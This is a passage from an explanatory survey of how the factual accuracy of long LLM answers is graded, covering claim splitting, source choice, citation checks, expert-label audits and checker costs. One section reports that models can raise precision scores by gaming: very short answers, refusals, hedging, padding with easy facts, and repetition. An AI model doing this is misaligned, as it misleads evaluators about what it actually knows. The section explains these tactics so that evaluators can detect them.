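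TriQua treats the population figure as the core of the claim and the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The judge checks all three together and marks which part is wrong, but each counts as a separate unit in the score, so a wrong year leaves two of the three units supported. TriQua also counts a repeated unit only once, even if the splitter attached it to several claims, so that a single error or easy fact doesn't affect the score several times.

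On 157 ChatGPT biographies that humans had checked, TriQua's scores with its largest Qwen model differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points. The difference was 9.2 points for TriQua without partial credit and 9.0 for VeriScore. These gains are small, and the comparison favors TriQua because the human scores, like TriQua's, counted small facts separately.

### Judging sentences or smaller claims

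Another option is to judge each claim whole. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared this with splitting on short claims that came with the relevant evidence, and judging claims whole worked best overall. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 86.2 with one model and 87.6 with another, against 85.9 and 83.5 for TriQua, which splits claims. TriQua was too strict because it rejected an entire claim if it rejected any part. However, the test suits whole-claim judging because it didn't cover open search, where the parts of a claim may need different documents.

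ElementCheck decides whether to check each sentence whole or in parts. A model lists the people, places and other entities in the sentence and notes which pairs the sentence connects. The system judges the sentence whole if all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart. Otherwise it judges each connected pair separately, with the full sentence still in view. One refuted pair is enough to refute the sentence. If some pairs remain unsettled, the system rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.

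The second search makes the biggest difference. In a version that examined every sentence in this detail, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o-mini caught from 16% to 52%, while the share of supported sentences the model recognized fell from 95% to 89%. Judging simple sentences whole then cut the share of sentences needing a second search from 59% to 21%. This lowered overall accuracy from 81.7% to 80.6%, but accuracy with supported and unsupported sentences weighted equally rose from 70.5% to 71.3%.

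Wang and colleagues also compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both had judged. The two were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8% and 74.4%, averaged over both groups). When they also had to separate contradicted sentences from unsettled ones, ElementCheck did better, scoring 57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%. The comparison put VeriScore at some disadvantage because its verdicts on smaller claims had to be matched to sentences and combined.

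There is little reason to split short, simple sentences. Splitting helps more when a sentence joins several facts, but the judge should still see the original wording.

### Counting what the evidence does not settle

Most systems count a claim that the evidence doesn't settle as unsupported, just like a false one. Song and colleagues combined the two because their annotators found so few contradictions. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) counted them separately in *Beyond Precision* and found the same pattern for six models on three sets of questions. Claims without support were always the largest group, and contradicted claims were fewer, though more common in biographies.

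The Norbridge passage has a precision of 0.50 if the unsettled claim about first appeals counts against it and 0.67 if the grader leaves that claim out. Counting unsettled claims as wrong penalizes true but obscure facts, while leaving them out rewards a model for inventing things that no document mentions. It is better to report all three shares, here 50% supported, 25% contradicted and 25% not settled. If a single number is necessary, counting unsettled claims as unsupported is safer, as long as nobody reads the other 50% as an error rate.

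Some systems replace the verdicts with degrees of support. One of the four checkers used in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates a probability for each claim from all the retrieved passages and how they relate to each other. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it more strongly, so the claim's probability is 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59.

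This is useful when sources conflict, but not when there is no evidence. Every claim starts at 0.5, and a claim without evidence stays there. The system counts a claim as supported only above 0.5, so it groups unsettled claims with false ones.

### Weighting claims by importance

A driver who wants to contest a fine needs to know the 14-day limit more than the year an office moved, but the formulas weight both claims equally. If the claim about the limit counted three times as much as each of the others, the passage's precision would rise from 2/4 to 4/6.

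Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much the usual practice of weighting all claims equally hides errors in important ones. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions and then falsify the most important fact in each. For example, a model might say that the solar system has nine planets but get the other details right. They also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and computed precision over the vital claims alone.

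| Type of question | Measure | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| One correct answer | Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Precision of vital claims | 82.7% | 75.4% |

Weighting made a large difference for questions with one correct answer but very little for open-ended ones. A biography, for example, has no single key fact, and GPT-4o labeled about 11 claims per open-ended answer as vital, so one error among them barely changes the score.

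A stricter measure flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers to questions with one correct answer, but also 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors. The same model wrote the answers, planted the errors, chose the weights and checked the claims, so the results may not carry over to other models or to what human readers consider important.

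Weighting claims by importance doesn't reveal omissions either. When Wanner and colleagues deleted the key fact instead of falsifying it, the precision of vital claims fell only from 72.8% to 72.2%.

Importance is more useful in measuring recall. Jafari and colleagues extract facts from documents about the question and have a model rate each one for relevance and for how central it is to the topic. Their weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts. If one fact has an importance of 2 and another 0.5, an answer with only the first scores 0.80, rather than the 0.50 it would get without weighting. Unlike K, this measure identifies which facts are missing, but it needs a list of expected facts, which is a reference key and can be wrong or incomplete like any other.

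## Choosing the sources to check against

The verdict on a claim depends on which document the grader checks it against. Suppose a model writes that drivers in the fictional town of Norbridge have 21 days to appeal a parking fine. That used to be the limit, but the council has since raised it to 28. The user attached an old council leaflet to the question, and the model cited a motoring blog that copied the leaflet. The grader could check the claim against four sources.

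| Where the grader looks | Verdict on "21 days" | What a pass means in general |
|---|---|---|
| The document supplied with the question (the old leaflet) | Supported | The claim stays within the document |
| The page that the answer cites (the blog) | Supported | A reader who follows the citation will find the claim there |
| Whatever a web search returns (some pages give 21 days, others 28) | Not settled | Pages that a search can find back the claim |
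| The primary source, found independently of the answer (the parking rules in force) | Contradicted | The document that establishes or records the fact contains the claim |

The right sources depend on what the score is for. The supplied document is enough to check whether a model summarizes a law firm's contracts faithfully, but checking whether it gives a driver the correct deadline requires the rules that set it.

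### A document supplied with the question

Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether models answer using only the information in a given document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 tasks, half of them private. Each task contains a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (word fragments), and the longest have 32,000. The tasks avoid mathematics and specialist knowledge.

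The grading has three steps:

1. Model judges check whether the answer meets the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate.
2. The judges check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.
3. Each judge's score is the share of accurate answers, and the final score is the average over the judges.

The first step stops a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company "faced challenges", which its annual report would support. In the original test, this step lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

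The test uses several judges because models tend to favor their own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the first version's three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and published new results in December 2025. The table compares some of these results with the same models' scores on FACTS Search, a test of short questions that models answer with a search engine.

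| Model | Long answers from a supplied document | Short answers with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

Staying within a document is a different skill from finding facts. The model o3 did well with a search engine but kept to the supplied document in barely a third of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor on documents but much higher on search.

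The percentages are less trustworthy than the comparison. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers that people had labeled as either grounded in the document (252) or ungrounded (68). The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 42 grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. Averaging the two judges' scores, as the leaderboard does, would have given this set about 70%, whereas the human labels give 79%.

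A pass also means only that the document supports the answer. Jacovi and colleagues forbid outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document. A model that was given the old Norbridge leaflet but correctly answered "28 days" would fail.

### The pages that an answer cites

Many answers now include links, so the obvious next step is to check them. *SourceCheckup* (2025) checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from answers to 800 medical questions. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements were not supported by the sources it gave, even when it could search the web. Some of those statements may still be true, but a reader can't confirm them from the links.

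People and models often disagree about whether a page supports a sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems to 36 queries. The judges rated 10,907 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited, as full, partial or no support. The human judges worked from scratch on 22 of the queries and saw GPT-4o's verdicts first on the other 14.

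People working from scratch gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 56% of the time. The table shows how often people and GPT-4o chose each verdict on those queries.

| Verdict | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o judged more leniently than people did. With half credit for partial support, its verdicts average 0.64 and the human verdicts average 0.53, so the choice of judge alone changes the score by 0.11. The choice matters less for ranking the systems, since Kendall's tau between the human and automatic rankings was above 0.79.

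When people could see GPT-4o's verdict, exact agreement rose to 72%. Some of this increase may come from people deferring to the verdict, although the queries also differed.

The human verdicts were not a reliable standard either. In a study of the disagreements, another person reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07). Both values are low and reflect one person's judgment, but one published example also favors GPT-4o. An answer claimed that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes someone who calls her "way less naive". The human judge chose "no support", which the instructions reserve for irrelevant passages, while GPT-4o chose "partial support".

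The judges also read only the first passage cited for each sentence, although answers could cite up to 20. Thakur and colleagues chose this limit so they could spend their budget on more queries. It affects every system's score, because a sentence whose second citation fully supports it could score zero.

They report two numbers, "weighted precision" and "weighted recall". Neither is precision in the sense of the share of claims that are supported. Suppose an answer has three sentences, and one cites a passage that fully supports it, one cites a passage that partly supports it, and one cites nothing. Full support earns 1 point and partial support earns 0.5, so the answer earns 1.5. Weighted precision divides this by the number of citations (1.5/2, or 0.75). Weighted recall, which TREC also used in 2025, divides it by the number of sentences (1.5/3, or 0.50), so only weighted recall penalizes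 a model for leaving statements without a citation.

### Real references, missing content

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist or because it doesn't contain the claim. The second failure is harder to notice because a reader who looks up the title finds a real paper on the right subject and may stop there.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a test that separates the two. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims each time. For everything except coding, the grading works as follows:

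1. A model extracts claims together with the works they cite.
2. The judge searches for each cited work, in up to five rounds, and opens web pages and PDFs in full.
3. A program selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the reference is correct and whether the work contains the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model cited a paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

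This failure turned out to be much more common than invented references. The table shows both rates for the research questions.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning version | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search nearly eliminated bad references, but half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond the works it cited. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference between the models' scores. If so, Claude scored better partly because it cited pages that were easier to read. A test of cited pages can reward a model for citing an encyclopedia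 instead of the study behind it.

The next table gives the overall hallucination rates by subject.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning version | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

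Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of any configuration in the paper. The models in the paper date from late 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models do.

The hallucination rates also include some true statements. A claim fails if the cited work supports only part of it. In the legal questions, it also fails if any detail of the citation is wrong, so a true statement of law with the wrong page number counts as a hallucination. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases, but that average combines rates per claim in three of the subjects with a rate per answer in coding.

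The judge seems to grade better when it opens the full text. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched those of two postgraduate students 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which uses only search snippets. This is modest evidence, because the difference is only seven or eight claims, all from research questions. The difference is still expected, since snippets often leave out qualifications.

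### Why support from a cited page can mislead

Even a perfect check of an answer against its cited page doesn't show whether the page is reliable. The page may be a weak source, like an anonymous forum post about a drug's side effects. It may be out of date, like the blog about Norbridge. Or it may be a summary that omits a condition, like the many papers that cited the 1980 letter on opioid addiction without mentioning that its patients were in the hospital.

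An answer can also cite a source chosen from many because it supports the claim. Suppose that nine trials of a supplement found no benefit and a tenth found a small one. An answer that claims a benefit and cites only the tenth trial will pass a check of its citations, since that trial does report a benefit. To detect the problem, a grader has to look for the other nine, which the answer doesn't mention.

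A web search helps only if the grader words the query neutrally. Several systems use the claim itself as the query, but a search for "21 days to appeal a Norbridge parking fine" will tend to favor pages that contain "21 days". A search for "time limit for appealing a Norbridge parking fine" is more likely to find the current rule.

To find a primary source independently, the grader starts from the claim rather than the answer's links and identifies who would have established or recorded the fact. For a time limit, that is the body that makes the rules, and for a drug's effect, it is the people who ran the trial. The grader then looks where they publish, such as a register of statutes, a court's website or a trial registry, and opens the version in force on the date the claim refers to.

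### Tracing a figure back to the study

A news item about the FACTS tests shows how tracing a claim to its source can change a verdict. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary lightly edited by people, states that the best language models "get facts wrong about one-third of the time". If a model's answer repeats this sentence and links to the article, a grader who opens the link will mark the claim as supported.

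The original paper by Cheng and colleagues contains no such finding. The nearest figure is the top overall score, 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, which leaves 31.2%. That remainder is not a share of facts, for several reasons:

- It is an average over four different tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions with web search and 46.1% on questions about images.
- Some answers failed without containing an error. About 11% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers about images contradicted nothing but left out essential facts. In the tests with short answers, declining to answer also counts against a model.
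- In the test with supplied documents, one unsupported claim fails a whole answer. If every answer made 20 independent claims, a failure rate of 31% would mean that fewer than 2% of the claims lacked support.
- The questions are harder than ordinary ones. One test kept only questions that five other models had all failed to answer from memory, and another dropped those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

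The plural "models" is also wrong, since the runner-up scored 62.1%. Checking the sentence against the paper changes the verdict from supported to unsupported. The paper does support a narrower claim, that the best model averaged 68.8% on four difficult tests in December 2025.

The number in the news item was roughly right, but its meaning had changed. A grader who traces a figure should therefore check its meaning as well as its value. It helps to write down what the original figure counts, in what population and at what date, before rereading the claim.

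The grader also has to read past the opening pages of the original. The introduction to HalluHard gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search, but the paper's results put GPT-5.2 at 38.2%. A grader who checked only the introduction would accept a claim that GPT-5.2 hallucinates 30% of the time, even though the results contradict it.

### When primary sources conflict

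Two sources that seem to conflict often describe different things. A statute may have changed between two editions, or one study may have covered children and the other adults. The grader should check dates, definitions and populations before treating the difference as a conflict.

If the sources really do conflict, one may still carry more authority on the question. A rule in force outranks a repealed one, a higher court's judgment outranks the decision it overturned, and a corrected dataset outranks the first release. On an empirical question, a careful review of all the evidence can outrank both sources.

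When two sources disagree and neither outranks the other, a fair grader marks an unqualified claim "not settled" and records both sources. A claim that the evidence is divided deserves to pass, because the sources do disagree.

Some graders use a harsher rule. Cheng and colleagues had people check the answers for one of the FACTS tests, and an answer was labeled "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if nothing online supported it, or if it was disputed. This makes sense for building a test in which every question has one clear answer, but in grading a long answer it would hide the difference between an error and an open question.

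### When the source is out of reach

Journals, standards bodies and legal databases often charge for access. A free copy or an earlier draft may be available on the researcher's own page or elsewhere online, and a library may have a subscription. Numbers in a draft can change before publication, so a mismatch with the draft may not be an error. An abstract can support a claim that it states outright, but a detail missing from the abstract may still be in the full paper.

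If none of this works, the grader should record the claim as unchecked rather than "not settled", because the evidence exists but nobody read it. HalluHard makes a similar distinction, instructing its judge to enter "N/A" and record no hallucination when a technical problem keeps it from opening a source.

Unchecked claims can change a score considerably. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and the grader finds support for 12, finds none for 3 and can't open the sources for the other 5. Precision among the checked claims is 12/15, or 0.80. Over all 20 claims, it could be from 0.60 to 0.85, depending on how many of the 5 unchecked claims are supported. A report should give the number of unchecked claims along with the 0.80. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by citing works that graders can't open.

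### When no primary source exists

Sometimes nobody has recorded the fact. The Norbridge council, for example, might never have counted how many first appeals it accepts, so no document could settle a claim that it accepts most of them. For an event long ago, the original record may be lost, leaving a later history as the best evidence. A grader can accept the history but should note that the evidence is secondhand.

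A missing record counts against a claim only if the record would normally exist and the grader has searched where it would be. If a court publishes a complete list of its judgments and a case isn't on it, the case is probably invented. Finding nothing about a minor painter in a web search is much weaker evidence.

Graders should give an invented citation its own entry in the results. The claim it was meant to support may still be true, so they still have to look for other evidence.

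Claims about obscure subjects need the most suspicion. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little known and others invented for the test. The models guessed wrongly more often about the real works than about the invented ones, which they more often declined to answer questions about. The researchers suspect that a few traces of a real work in the training data can encourage a guess. Claims for which a grader finds no evidence are therefore probably wrong more often than the rest, which is another reason to include them in the score.

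## Testing the source checker and counting its cost

A source checker makes mistakes, so it needs testing before anyone relies on its scores. The usual test compares its verdicts with human labels for the same claims. But people make mistakes too, especially with specialist claims that can take hours to check, and when a label is wrong, the checker's correct verdict counts as an error.

### How often specialists get it right

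In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable expert labels are. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, all of whom had published in the area they would be checking. AI research tools wrote long reports on questions the students had posed. Each student picked the three reports they felt most confident about and, working alone, labeled about 40 claims in each.

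The 621 claims in the test included 143 with known answers. Huang and colleagues had put an error into 120 of these. For example, they changed one report's estimate of the share of soil bacteria that carry an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The students knew that some claims were hidden tests but not which ones, and their full pay depended on passing.

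The students labeled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so in at least 33 of their 56 mistakes, the students failed to catch an error.

### Letting a checker dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues therefore treat labels as provisional. Their procedure, audit-then-score, has four steps:

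1. A checker judges every claim and explains its verdict.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence as a challenge.
3. An auditor compares the challenge with the reasons for the current label and changes the label only if the challenge has better evidence.
4. The revised labels become a new version of the test, and the checker receives its score on that version.

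The students served as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger checker each time. They knew that both the checker's verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes, but they didn't know how good the checker was.

| Round | Checker | Hidden claims labeled correctly | Claims that needed expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 |
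| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' time. Judging a dispute with the evidence at hand seems quicker and more reliable than labeling a claim from scratch.

The main risk is a persuasive but wrong challenge. In the first round, the checker was wrong and the student right on 23 hidden claims. The students kept their label on 19 of these and changed it on 4, which is only 2.8% of all the hidden claims but 17% of the cases where a challenge could have misled them. On another 16 claims the student and the checker were both wrong, and a procedure that starts from disagreement can't find such errors.

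To limit the damage, Huang and colleagues keep hidden claims in the test and plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They also tried accepting a change only if a second, automatic auditor agreed. This raised accuracy slightly in round 2 and lowered it slightly in round 3.

The 90.9% mostly measures how well the procedure catches planted errors, because 84% of the hidden claims were false. Only 23 were true, which is too few to estimate well how often the auditors reject a correct claim.

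### The 27.5-point gap

Huang and colleagues used the final labels to compare checkers. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, runs several searches, summarizes the documents it finds, and then runs follow-up queries on each document about the details of the claim. With GPT-4.1 it was right on 83.4% of the claims, compared with 55.9% for SAFE, the 2024 system that judges single facts from search results, and 52.5% for VeriScore. Going by the published shares, roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both older systems.

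These checkers mostly erred by rejecting supported claims. SAFE recognized only 40.6% of them. In contrast, GPT-Researcher, a research tool that Huang and colleagues adapted as a checker, recognized 98.9% of the supported claims but also accepted about three quarters of the unsupported ones, often because a document was merely on the same topic.

The 27.5-point gap probably overstates DeepFact-Eval's advantage. Versions of DeepFact-Eval submitted the challenges in two of the three rounds, so the labels may favor its way of searching. SAFE was also at a disadvantage because a sentence failed if any fact in it failed.

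Older test sets have label errors too. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and in 12 of those cases the evidence supplied with the claim didn't justify the label. One claim, that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, was labeled as supported, although the study's finding of no convincing link applied only to common variants. After reviewing the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%. They did not review the cases where the checker's verdict matched the label, so any mistakes the two share still count as correct.

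### How the remaining errors show up

A checker often counts a claim as false because its search found nothing. SAFE and VeriScore tended to do this in Huang and colleagues' test. The typical sign of this error is a long list of unsupported claims with hardly any contradicted ones. Searching again with different words, or in a different collection of documents, can show whether the evidence exists.

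Sometimes the search finds the right page, but the snippet leaves out the sentence needed to judge the claim. *FASTFACT* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained scattered growth figures but no sales for the whole period, so it found too little evidence for a verdict. One of the full pages listed sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015, which works out to about 37% a year, so the claim is wrong. The snippets averaged 24 words and the pages about 7,054. Opening the pages is worthwhile if many unsettled claims come with snippets on exactly the right topic.

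A judge can also fall back on memory. FastFact, the checker that Wan and colleagues built, does this deliberately to save searches. The model that extracts the claims also gives each one a verdict, and FastFact accepts that verdict without a search if the model assigned it a high enough probability. But these probabilities may not be informative. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that when a judge wrote its verdicts in a structured format, more than 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999. A threshold would then accept nearly every verdict, right or wrong. Some commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

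Testers can detect reliance on memory by giving the judge famous true claims together with unrelated documents. The judge should answer "not settled", and an answer of "supported" suggests that it relied on memory instead of the documents.

When people can't recheck every verdict, they can start with the doubtful ones. To find these, Qi and colleagues look for warning signs in the judge's written reasoning, such as steps that support a different verdict or quotations that don't appear in the source. They tested this on three kinds of check in an internal system at the company Indeed. If people had rechecked the least trustworthy 17% to 23% of verdicts, they would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on these data, so the method may catch fewer errors elsewhere.

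### Higher precision without better knowledge

The simplest way to raise a model's precision without improving its knowledge is to have it make fewer claims. Amatya and colleagues trained one small model with five methods meant to improve factual accuracy. The version with the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, wrote answers of about three words with 0.4 supported claims on average. Before this training, the model had a precision of 35.1% and 12 supported claims per biography.

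Refusing to answer has the same effect if the score ignores refusals. On 500 short questions, one published model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Hedging is harder to spot. A checker can reject the claim "The council accepts most first appeals." If the answer instead says "The council may well accept a first appeal," a single successful appeal would support it, or the checker may set it aside as speculation. Either way, the unsupported claim no longer lowers the score.

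A model can also raise an answer's precision by adding easy true claims. If 5 of 10 claims have support, adding 10 obvious truths raises the precision from 0.50 to 0.75. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained wrote that it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the part of the training reward that measures support, where the maximum is just under 1. Repeating a claim can also raise the score. VeriScore gave another answer separate credit for "was a community leader" and "was an community leader".

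Each of these leaves traces in figures that an evaluator can easily collect.

| How precision rises | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Short answers | Few supported claims per answer |
| Refusals | A high refusal rate, and fewer correct answers in total |
| Hedging | Fewer checkable claims per sentence, and more words such as "may" and "some" |
| Easy or irrelevant claims | Precision drops after removing claims that don't address the question |
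| Repetition | The number of claims drops after merging duplicates |

F1@K, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims, catches short answers but not padding. Wan and colleagues propose a version that also lowers the score when the count exceeds the target:

R = 2/(1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

S is the number of supported claims that the checker found, K′ is the number of valid claims that people counted in the same answer, and γ sets how steep the penalty is. R is 1 when S equals K′ and falls as S moves above or below K′. This penalizes a checker that splits one fact into five, but not a model that pads its answer with separate facts, because the padding raises both S and K′.

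### How much the score depends on the setup

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported mostly negative results for the five training methods. They reproduced some individual gains, but not the full published results of any method. In a common test, only two long-answer scores were significantly better than the untrained model's. One came from the three-word biographies, and the other was a gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after removing irrelevant claims. Each method had only one small training run, so the methods may work better at full scale.

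The findings about the metrics matter more for graders, because changing the evaluation moved the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. Two of the trained models also moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking.

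An earlier paper, *FactAlign* (2024), replaced SAFE's web search with a Wikipedia retriever to save money and found that this made little difference. Across answers, the number of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and the number of unsupported claims 0.82. This is compatible with the result from Amatya and colleagues, because a correlation shows only that the counts rise and fall together. It would be 1 even if the new source halved every count. Their Wikipedia check was also narrow, since it used only the article about the person.

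Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge also changed up to a third of the labels on one set of short questions. When Amatya and colleagues used an older method to generate a new set of questions, the same model's scores shifted by about 19 points, so scores from different versions of a test are not comparable.

Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, using search results and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels matched, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The search results supported the other 35% of rejected claims, so the judge had misread adequate evidence. If these rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, its precision would be about 57% rather than the measured 35%. This estimate is rough because the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, but it shows why a test of the checker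 has to include rejected claims.

Small differences between models need particular care. Grading one model twice on 64 questions gave scores 1.5 points apart, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Grading two models in one session on the same 190 questions was precise enough to confirm a difference of 2.7 points.

### A budget for 500 answers

Suppose an evaluator has 500 answers with 30 claims each, or 15,000 claims. In the data behind Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, an average answer had 23 claims in 14 sentences, so 30 claims would take about 18 sentences. Wan and colleagues give formulas for the minimum work that several checkers need. With N sentences and M claims per answer, and k searches per claim, they are:

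- **VeriScore**: N + M model calls and kM searches
- **SAFE**: N + (3 + k)M model calls and kM searches

SAFE needs more calls because it rewrites each claim, tests its relevance and has a model write every search query. The table assumes one search per claim and a reference key with 12 points. For FastFact, it also assumes that the model reads each answer in one piece and settles half of the claims from memory.

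| Method | Web searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reference key, all points in one request | 0 | 500 |
| Reference key, one request per point | 0 | 6,000 |
| VeriScore | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| SAFE | 15,000 | 69,000 |
| VeriFastScore | 9,000 | 500 |
| FastFact | 7,500 | 8,000 |

VeriScore therefore needs four times as many model calls as a key with one request per point, plus 15,000 searches that the key doesn't need. A second search per claim would add 15,000 searches to both VeriScore and SAFE, and 15,000 model calls to SAFE.

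More thorough checking costs far more. DeepFact-Eval checks whole sentences, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it costs $1.16 per sentence at December 2025 prices, or about $10,400 for 9,000 sentences. Checking ten related sentences together lowers the cost to $0.21 per sentence, or about $1,900 in total, but also lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

The table leaves out the work of writing the keys. If the 500 answers come from five models that answered the same 100 questions, people have to prepare 100 keys. Editing a model's draft took NIST's assessors about an hour per question, so the keys would take about 100 hours. Grading a sixth model would need no new keys, while a source check would have to cover 3,000 new claims. For questions that nobody will use again, the source check may be cheaper.

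### What the faster checkers give up

VeriFastScore replaces VeriScore's many model calls with one. It searches the web for each sentence of the answer, combines the results, and has a small model list the claims and judge them in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on VeriScore's verdicts. Searching by sentence instead of by claim cut search costs by 39%.

The VeriFastScore paper reports that its checker is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The average times it lists, 104 seconds per answer for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of only 4.5, perhaps because the speedups were averaged differently. If these times are scaled up to 30 claims per answer, checking the 500 answers one after another would take about 19 hours with VeriScore and about 4 with VeriFastScore.

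VeriFastScore loses little accuracy when used to compare models and more when used to score single answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore's across a dozen models and 0.80 across individual answers. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of the claims, a different one on 17.6%, and missed 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with human judgments, so VeriFastScore may also have learned to reject claims that the evidence supports.

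Wan and colleagues compared FastFact with human annotators. Ten annotators spent more than 500 hours correcting its claims and verdicts on 400 answers. They chose the same verdict as FastFact 85.3% of the time, and 92.9% of the time when the only options were supported, unsupported and irrelevant. The annotators started from FastFact's own output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

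FastFact's average score was 0.78, close to the human average of 0.79, but only because larger errors canceled out. It scored biographies too high (0.68, compared with 0.52 from people) and the longest answers, which included essays and advice, too low (0.77, compared with 0.89). Anyone who uses FastFact on a single type of question should first compare its scores with human ones on that type.

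## Using both methods on the same answers

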